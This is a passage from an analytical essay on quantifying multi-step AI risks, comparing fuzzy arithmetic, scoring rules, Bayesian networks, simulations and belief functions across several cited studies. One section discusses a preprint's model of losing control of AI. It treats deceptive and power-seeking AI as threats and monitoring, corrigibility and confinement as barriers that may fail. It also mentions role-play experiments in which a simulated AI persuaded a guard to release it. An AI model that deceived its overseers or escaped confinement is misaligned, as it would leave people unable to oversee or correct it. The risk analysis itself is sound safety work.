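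Multiplying the fuzzy numbers also fails to preserve their confidence levels. At alpha 0.05, each of the four steps has an interval with at least 95% confidence. The expert may be wrong about a different step each time, so the chance that at least one interval misses could be as high as 20%. The chain's interval, about 0.00035 to 0.026, therefore has a guaranteed confidence of only 80%. At alpha 0.25, the guarantee falls to zero. An analyst who reports "95%" for the chain assumes that the four intervals tend to hold or fail together.

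### Scoring a forecast of 0.003

Over many cases, an analyst averages the Brier scores. Suppose the forecast for C is 0.3 and monitoring misses three of ten actions. The average is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10, or 0.21. Someone who forecast 0.1 would score 0.25, and so would someone who forecast 0.5. In general, if an event occurs at the rate q, a constant forecast f has an average score of

q × (1 − q) + (f − q)²

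The first part is the same for everyone. The second is zero only when the forecast equals the observed rate.

The formula works equally well for a forecast of 0.003, but judging a forecast that small takes many cases. After one harmless deployment, it scores 0.000009, and a forecast of 0 scores slightly better. The next table assumes that 30 out of 10,000 deployments end in harm. It also includes the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

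| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.003720 | 0.0409 |
| 0.003 | 0.002991 | 0.0204 |
| 0.0003 | 0.002998 | 0.0246 |
| 0 | 0.003000 | Infinite |

Both scores rank a forecast of 0.003 first, but the Brier score hardly distinguishes it from a forecast ten times too low, or even from a claim that harm is impossible. The logarithmic score separates these forecasts more clearly, so it suits rare failures better.

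The company can also score the steps separately, which takes fewer deployments. Out of 1,000 deployments, only about three will end in harm, but about 100 will involve an out-of-scope action and can be used to test the 0.2 estimate for the permission check. If the deployments all use the same model and software, their failures may be related, and 1,000 deployments will then provide less evidence than 1,000 independent cases.

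An analyst has to defuzzify a fuzzy number such as (0.0003, 0.003, 0.028) before using it in either formula. If 60 of 10,000 deployments end in harm, the rate is 0.006. The most typical value, 0.003, and the centre of gravity, 0.009, are equally far from that rate, while defuzzifying each step first gives 0.0045, which is closer. The score therefore depends on the analyst's choice of method as well as the experts' knowledge. An analyst who doesn't commit to a method in advance can usually find one that makes the forecast look good.

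The alternative is a rule for when an outcome counts against the whole fuzzy number. With the 80% interval above, the company could treat fewer than 4 or more than 257 harmful outcomes in 10,000 deployments as a miss. The rule must also penalize wide intervals, because otherwise an expert could always answer "between 0 and 1" and never be wrong.

### Words against nuclear failure records

Nuclear engineering has failure records that verbal estimates can be checked against. In *Framework, Approach and System of Intelligent Fault Tree Analysis for Nuclear Safety*, Purba (2013) had experts rate failures in reactor protection systems, which shut a reactor down when something goes wrong. The experts used seven terms from "very low" to "very high", each standing for a triangular fuzzy number. Purba then converted the merged ratings into failure rates and compared these with documented rates.

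One comparison used reliability data for the Babcock & Wilcox protection system to calculate the relative errors of five defuzzification techniques. Another covered 37 basic events from the fault tree of a Combustion Engineering system. Purba concluded that the fuzzy approach "seems to be a sound alternative" when there are no failure records and expert opinion is the only source of data.

Purba built the scale's seven fuzzy numbers from published nuclear failure data, and the part of the thesis that tests the method on the Babcock & Wilcox data also reports experiments to find some of the method's parameters. The tests therefore measure how well experts can place a component on a scale made for such components. A stricter test would build the scale from half of the components and check it on the other half. A scale made from similar components is useful for a reactor part that lacks its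 own failure record, but an analyst who rates a new AI agent has no collection of similar agents from which to build one.

Purba compared defuzzification techniques with one another, and his software's results with those of SAPHIRE, an established fault tree program. The two programs gave similar outputs for the Combustion Engineering system. Some of that agreement was to be expected, because Purba used verbal ratings for only some of the basic events and ordinary failure probabilities for the rest. The thesis notes that experts are more comfortable with words, but Purba didn't test whether the same experts would have been more or less accurate if they had given numbers.

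### Two event trees for a gas well

Milton-Thompson, Javadi and colleagues (2021) compared fuzzy and conventional trees in *Developing a fuzzy logic-based risk assessment for groundwater contamination*. They estimated how often gas would escape from a well and reach groundwater while operators inject fluid at high pressure during hydraulic fracturing. The initiating event is a failure of the innermost barrier, such as the steel production casing. Later branches include failures of the cement around the casing and of the outer casing.

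The failure rates of the steel parts came from industry data. Seven experts, three from academia and four from industry, rated the causes of cement failure and pressure loss in words. Four or five of them answered for each fault tree. The researchers merged the answers with Hsu and Chen's similarity method, took the centre of gravity of the result and converted it to a probability with Onisawa's formula. The conventional figures came from Rish's 2005 model of waste-injection wells.

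The table gives some of the results as failures per billion injection stages. The leaks are for a Canadian well design.

| Event | Fuzzy | Conventional | Fuzzy result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection pressure exceeds the pressure in a protective gap | 1.3 | 0.26 | 5 times higher |
| Gas finds a vertical path through the cement | 34 million | 24,000 | 1,400 times higher |
| Leak into permeable rock | 6,350 | 120,000 | 19 times lower |
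| Leak beside gas-bearing rock | 217 | 2.9 | 75 times higher |
| Leak at the depth of the aquifer | 0.0009 | 1.4 | 1,600 times lower |

Milton-Thompson and colleagues describe the two methods' leak estimates as similar and present the comparison as a validation of fuzzy methods, but the figures don't support this. Even the closest match, in the first row, depends on a unit conversion. The researchers multiply a daily figure by four to get one per stage, although they say that injection lasts four hours, a sixth of a day. Dividing the daily figure by six instead would make the gap about 120-fold.

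The trees differ in structure as well as inputs. Only the fuzzy tree includes horizontal gaps in the cement as a separate barrier, with a failure probability of 0.00836. Without that barrier, the fuzzy estimate for a leak into permeable rock would be about 760,000 per billion, which is six times the conventional figure instead of one nineteenth of it. The remaining difference comes from the failure rate of the steel casing, which the fuzzy version took from industry data. That row is therefore not evidence of whether experts' words are accurate.

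One apparent advantage of the fuzzy approach was its treatment of human error. Rish gave three operator errors the same probability, 0.0012 per stage after conversion, while the experts gave them different figures, from 0.00088 to 0.00144. The researchers consider the varied figures more realistic, and they may be right, but the study has no count of operator errors to check this against. Experts could also have made the same distinctions by giving numerical estimates.

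The study compares its estimate with recorded failures once. Adding the probabilities of the three leak routes gives 0.0000066, or about 0.0007%. Of 19,337 wells drilled in the same Canadian gas field, 26 had leaked gas to the surface, which is 0.13%, or about 200 times the estimate. The calculation did not use these 26 leaks, so the scale had not been fitted to them. But the leaks could have started at any time in a well's life and by any route, whereas the model covers only leaks that start with a casing failure during injection. The comparison therefore could not have shown whether the fuzzy estimate was right or wrong, however close the two figures were.

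The researchers also turned their final probabilities back into words. They described the Canadian design's probability, about 7 in a million, as "very low", and used the same term for a British design with an extra pressure barrier, at about 9 in a hundred billion billion. The first estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of many trillions and the published term would still apply.

Again, no group of experts gave ordinary probabilities for the same events. The comparison was with an older model of a different kind of well, so the study can't separate the effect of using words from the effects of asking different people and drawing a different tree.

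A company could run a cleaner test on steps that fail often enough for the failures to be counted, such as permission checks and data restores. It would fix the word scale, the defuzzification method and the scoring method before anyone saw the records, then randomly assign half its experts to rate each step in words and half to give a probability with a 90% range. If the two groups scored about equally well, the company could let experts use whichever form they found easier.

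## How multi-step AI risks are estimated in practice

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly describe in words the capabilities that should trigger extra safeguards, and don't usually estimate how likely a failure chain is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds for cyberattacks. Those from Amazon and the AI company Magic, for example, don't give the probability of an attack. Amazon's covers a model that gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift" in finding and exploiting software flaws, but has no figure for how much help is material. Magic is more exact. One of its criteria is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure.

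Researchers have proposed ways to estimate the probability that a capability leads to harm. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues compares two leading proposals, a simulation of attack scenarios and a Bayesian network, both of which use ordinary probabilities. Fuzzy methods have also been applied to AI, but in the following example they rank separate risks instead of following a chain of steps.

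### A fuzzy ranking of procurement risks

In *Fuzzy Failure Modes Effect and Criticality Analysis of the Procurement Process*, Alshehhi, Cheaitou and Rashid (2023) ranked the risks that public bodies in the United Arab Emirates face when they buy AI systems. They drew up a list of risks from earlier research and 40 interviews with practitioners, then collected ratings from 15 experts.

The method builds on a standard engineering technique for ranking the ways a system can fail. Each failure gets three scores from 1 to 10, for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. The product of these scores, called the risk priority number, can be as high as 1,000.

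Multiplying such scores can mislead. On this study's scale, an occurrence score of 10 means a failure in one case out of two, and a score of 2 means one in 20,000. A very minor failure that scores 10 for occurrence, 2 for severity and 5 for detection has a risk priority number of 100. A failure serious enough to injure someone has the same number if it scores 2, 10 and 5.

The fuzzy version replaces the multiplication with 1,000 if-then rules, one for each combination of scores. An average occurrence score of 6.4 might fit "moderate" to degree 0.6 and "moderately high" to degree 0.4, so rules for both terms apply. Each rule's conclusion is a fuzzy set such as "low" or "medium". The software cuts off each set at the degree to which its rule applies, merges the resulting sets and takes the centre of gravity of the merged set as the final score.

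Privacy and security, integration with existing systems, malfunctions and ethical problems ranked as the main risks. Alshehhi and colleagues compared the fuzzy scores with the ordinary ones and concluded that the fuzzy scores give a realistic picture of the ranking. But they would need records of purchases that went wrong to tell which ranking is better.

The rules also have the weakness of the ordinary score, because the researchers used the risk priority number to set each rule's conclusion. In their example rule, they multiply 10 by 6 by 6 to get 360 and label the result "high", although "high" starts at 800 on their own output scale. They also averaged the severity and detection ratings before making them fuzzy, so the fuzzy scores don't reflect any disagreement among the 15 experts.

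The study scores each risk separately, so if poor integration causes a malfunction, the two appear as unlinked entries in the list. To turn the list into a fuzzy event tree, the experts would have to rate how likely a malfunction is once integration has failed. This would produce a fuzzy probability of harm instead of a rank. A ministry may not need that probability if it only wants to know which part of a contract to tighten first.

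### Simulating an attack from expert estimates

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They estimate each of these first without AI and then with it.

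| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $12 million | $36 million |

The expected damage triples, although no factor rises by more than 60%. An analyst who considered only the probability of success would find a 50% increase.

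The probability that an attack succeeds is calculated from a chain of steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues choose which chains to model by combining lists of attackers, targets and methods. Their example lists give 560 combinations, which they narrow to a small set based on past attacks and plausibility. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars.

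Researchers connect a chain of steps to a particular AI model by asking experts about benchmark tasks. A typical question is how likely a crime group would be to complete a step if its AI could solve a given task but almost nothing harder. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, discuss their answers and revise them. An analyst can then interpolate between these levels and use a new model's benchmark score to estimate its effect on that step.

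Each answer consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 0.3, and she is 80% sure that the true probability is between 0.2 and 0.5. The analyst looks for a matching beta distribution, a curve that covers the range from 0 to 1. The one with parameters 5 and 10 peaks at about 0.31 and puts 78% of the probability between 0.2 and 0.5, 13% below 0.2 and 9% above 0.5.

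The fuzzy number for "fairly low", (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), uses the same three values as the expert's answer but gives any value below 0.2 or above 0.5 a grade of 0. An analyst who converted her answer into this fuzzy number would drop the 20% chance she gave to being wrong.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the steps. Each round draws all its values from one expert's answers, which keeps opposing views separate. In the agent example, where one camp rated every step "low" and the other rated every step "high", about half the rounds would give a chain probability near 0.0016 and the other half near 0.41. Merging the two camps' ratings would instead give 0.0625.

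The simulation supports statements such as "there is a 10% probability that yearly damage will exceed $50 million". A fuzzy version would take words as input and output a fuzzy amount of damage. It could give the possibility of exceeding $50 million but not the probability, so an insurer couldn't use it to set a premium. It might save the experts some time, since one model can take them up to a month of part-time work. But they would still have to think through each step at five levels of capability, which probably takes most of that time.

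Because experts are expensive, Murray and colleagues also tried language models as estimators, each with the profile of a different security specialist. Estimates based on two benchmarks of similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of systems built in the same way.

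In a small test of the review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and it doesn't show that the other nine figures were correct.

They also give two reasons their totals may be too low. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, so they miss rare attacks with enormous losses. The model also leaves out some ways an attack could succeed and makes no allowance for them.

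### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

Murray and colleagues place their attack steps inside a simple Bayesian network. Jackson and colleagues build their method around such a network to measure how close an AI model is to an intolerable level of risk. Each node in a Bayesian network represents an uncertain quantity, and the arrows show which quantities influence which. Each node also has a table that lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it.

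Their example network for phishing links the quality of AI-written text and the strength of an email filter to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. They also cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in automated, personalised messages, compared with 12% for conventional phishing. To use invented figures, suppose half of all phishing messages are personalised, and the filter lets through 20% of those and 5% of the rest.

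| Message | Share of messages | Passes the filter | Employee clicks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-personalised | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Conventional | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.003 |

The probability that a message gets past the filter and the employee clicks is 0.057. Multiplying the filter's average failure rate (0.125) by the average click rate (0.33) gives only 0.041, which is too low because well-written messages tend to fool both the filter and the employee. If an employee has clicked, the analyst can also infer that the message was AI-personalised with probability 0.054 / 0.057, or 95%.

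The network can also be updated with new evidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. If an engineer puts the failure rate of a permission check at 0.2 and the analyst counts her opinion as ten observations, her estimate is treated as two failures in ten. If the check then fails in 4 of 40 tests, the new estimate is 6 in 50, or 0.12. Fuzzy multiplication has no corresponding rule for updating a rating of "low" after a test.

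The final node might have the states "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". Unlike the terms on a fuzzy scale, these states don't overlap, so the risk is in exactly one of them and their probabilities add up to 1. Somebody therefore has to draw sharp lines between them, for example at yearly losses of $1 billion. In a fuzzy version, the grade of "intolerable" could rise gradually from 0 at $500 million to 1 at $1.5 billion, and the network would report an average grade. A small change in losses would no longer move a case from one state to another, but a regulator deciding whether to stop a deployment would still need a cut-off.

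An analyst could also make the inputs fuzzy, but reasoning backwards then requires care. Suppose the click rate for personalised messages is (0.4, 0.54, 0.7) instead of exactly 0.54. The probability that a successful message was AI-personalised is

0.1 × click rate / (0.1 × click rate + 0.003)

The click rate appears twice, so the analyst must again use the same value in both places. This gives a range of 0.93 to 0.96, whereas calculating the top and bottom separately gives 0.55 to 1.63.

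Jackson and colleagues reject several alternatives to Bayesian networks. They argue that high, medium and low labels are too coarse to reflect small changes in an AI model's abilities, which is a fair criticism if the labels don't correspond to numerical ranges. They also argue that Monte Carlo simulation usually needs historical data, but this objection is too strong because Murray and colleagues' simulation relies largely on expert estimates.

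In a Bayesian network, nodes that allow only success or failure can't represent partial success. The probability tables also grow quickly. An outcome with five influences of three states each needs 243 rows, many of which only an expert could fill in. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they don't easily represent attackers who adapt to a filter while its designers adapt to them. There is also still no standard method for converting AI evaluation results into the probabilities a node needs.

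### A one-in-eight chance of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 gives a median estimate of 12.8% for the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bow-tie diagram, in which a fault tree on the left leads to one central event and an event tree on the right leads away from it.

The left side has six threats, such as power-seeking or deceptive AI systems, and each threat has two or three barriers. For deceptive systems, the threat has a probability of 0.2. The three barriers are training the system to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques meant to keep its goals in line with people's. They fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. The path therefore contributes

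0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027

The six paths add up to about 12.4%. A simulation of 1,000 rounds, with triangular distributions for all 23 inputs, gave a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The interval is narrow mainly because the inputs vary independently and their errors cancel out, though the paper presents it as a sign of robustness. Other calculations with the same inputs give much wider ranges.

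| Calculation | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|
| Independent draws, 90% interval | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| All six threat probabilities at their lowest or highest values | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| All 23 inputs at their lowest or highest values | 4.3% to 30% |
| Most typical inputs, with the barriers against each threat failing together as often as possible | Up to 38% |

The range in the second row comes from the preprint's sensitivity analysis, and both ends lie outside the 90% interval. The third row shows what a fuzzy version would report at alpha 0, which is the fuzzy number's full range, from 0.043 to 0.30. Its peak would be at 0.124. The inputs are already triangles, so the analyst would not have to ask the experts anything new. Readers would see how much the answer depends on the inputs, but they would lose the average needed for a cost-benefit calculation.

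Even the widest range depends on the input ranges being correct. The authors inferred many of these inputs from sources that give no such figures. For example, they assume that attempts to confine an AI system fail 50% to 70% of the time, based partly on role-playing experiments in which a person acting as the AI sometimes persuaded a human guard to let it out. They note that their result agrees with published expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because they had used several of the same experts to set the inputs.

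The right side of the diagram has a more basic problem. The paper reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and concludes that safeguards would then keep the average outcome low to moderate. But its formula multiplies the severity of each consequence by the probability of losing control, so the 1.85 already includes the roughly 87% of cases in which control is kept. Without that factor, the paper's typical values add up to about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the six consequences overlap.

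A model with doubtful totals can still help to rank safeguards. Jackson and colleagues argue in a workshop paper that agreement between two models on which measure works best can matter more than agreement on the amount of damage. In the bow-tie model, setting alignment techniques to their most effective values reduces the risk by 10.5%, more than any other group of barriers tested. The tests did not include limits on computing power and model size, which guard against three of the six threats. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 11.5% for these limits, so they would rank first.

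### Bands instead of fuzzy numbers

A framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) stays closer to verbal ratings. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, assessors review an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the features that make them possible. They consider harms that could come from the system's incompetence as well as from its capabilities. They record the results in a report card, along with the assumptions behind them.

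The framework doesn't ask for exact probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, it uses broad bands that span powers of ten, and a matrix combines the band for likelihood with one for severity to give one of ten risk levels. For likelihood, it suggests a short chain:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Bands suit assessors who can tell one in 100 from one in 10,000 but not from one in 150. They resemble the terms on a logarithmic fuzzy scale but have sharp edges, so a small change in one factor can move a scenario into a different band. If the three factors are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03, their product is 0.0009, which falls in the band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the last factor is 0.04, the product is 0.0012, which falls in the next band up.

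A fuzzy version would replace the bands with overlapping triangles on the same logarithmic scale, each peaking in the middle of a band. The first product would then have grades of about 0.55 in the lower band and 0.45 in the upper band, and the second would have grades of about 0.42 and 0.58. The report card could show that the scenario is borderline both times.

Fuzzy arithmetic would also show how uncertainty builds up along the chain. If an assessor knows each of three factors only to within a power of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a range of three powers of ten. For example, factors of 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.01 to 0.1 give a result between 0.00001 and 0.01. An assessor who reported a single band would hide most of that range. However, the fuzzy version would make the report card more complicated, and some readers would find a pair of grades harder to act on than one level.

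### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes replacing or supplementing the single probability with two numbers, belief and plausibility. He illustrates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. If you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

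Lohn represents an expert's view of a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: confidence that it will happen, confidence that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who claims to know everything relevant might give [0.25, 0.75, 0], and one who knows almost nothing might give [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], but both triplets give a probability of 0.25.

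Combining two experts requires a rule. Suppose their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The calculation multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both for a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- In conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

The available rules treat the 0.29 differently. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The table also includes two of Lohn's other cases, one in which the experts have no evidence against a catastrophe and one in which the analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable and treats the rest as ignorance.

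| Experts' triplets | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0] | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8] | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The combined estimate can differ fourfold depending on whether the analyst treats the experts' opinions as independent. Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% for the probability of a catastrophe into 4.2%, which is lower than either. The rule treats the experts as independent sources, each with strong evidence against a catastrophe, and two such sources together are more convincing than one. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the analyst starts from even odds. If the experts have merely read the same articles, logarithmic pooling is the better choice and gives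 about 17%.

Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when the sources conflict strongly. Suppose two investigators are looking for the cause of a data loss. One is 99% sure that it was a hidden instruction, the other is 99% sure that it was an ambiguous request, and each gives the remaining 1% to a database fault. The fault is the only cause they both consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it a belief of 1. Yager's rule gives it a belief of 0.0001 and assigns the remaining 0.9999 to ignorance, which better describes what the two investigators know together.

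A fuzzy probability grades how well each possible value of a probability fits, whereas a triplet divides one unit of confidence among "yes", "no" and "don't know". The triplet does not show which probabilities between belief and plausibility fit best. Lohn also cautions that belief and plausibility are not always limits on the probability. For instance, combining the above experts' estimates by Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility, which matches neither expert's own figure.

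Lohn applies his method to a single question, not to a failure chain. If an analyst treats belief and plausibility as limits on each branch probability, they can be used in an event tree. In the agent example, using the lowest and highest values of each triangle as belief and plausibility gives the same outer range as the fuzzy result, 0.0003 to 0.028, but without the peak at 0.003.

The values in the triplet could also be fuzzy numbers. An expert might call the evidence for a catastrophe "very low", (0.05, 0.1, 0.2), and the evidence against it "medium", (0.3, 0.5, 0.7). Subtracting both from 1 leaves (0.1, 0.4, 0.65) for ignorance, and the plausibility is 1 minus "medium", or (0.3, 0.5, 0.7). The expert would no longer have to put exact figures on the strength of evidence. However, policymakers would have to interpret two fuzzy numbers instead of two ordinary ones, which works against Lohn's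 aim of making uncertainty easier to discuss.

Lohn acknowledges the method's limits. Different rules give different answers, no rule is always right, and some produce paradoxes. Experts who cannot know the probability of a catastrophe also cannot measure the strength of the evidence precisely. Their answers might even be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with those. But they might also be more accurate if it is easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether her claim is true, as it can be with witnesses in court. Settling this would take more catastrophes than Lohn hopes will ever happen. His main argument for the method is that it helps people think and talk about risk more clearly.
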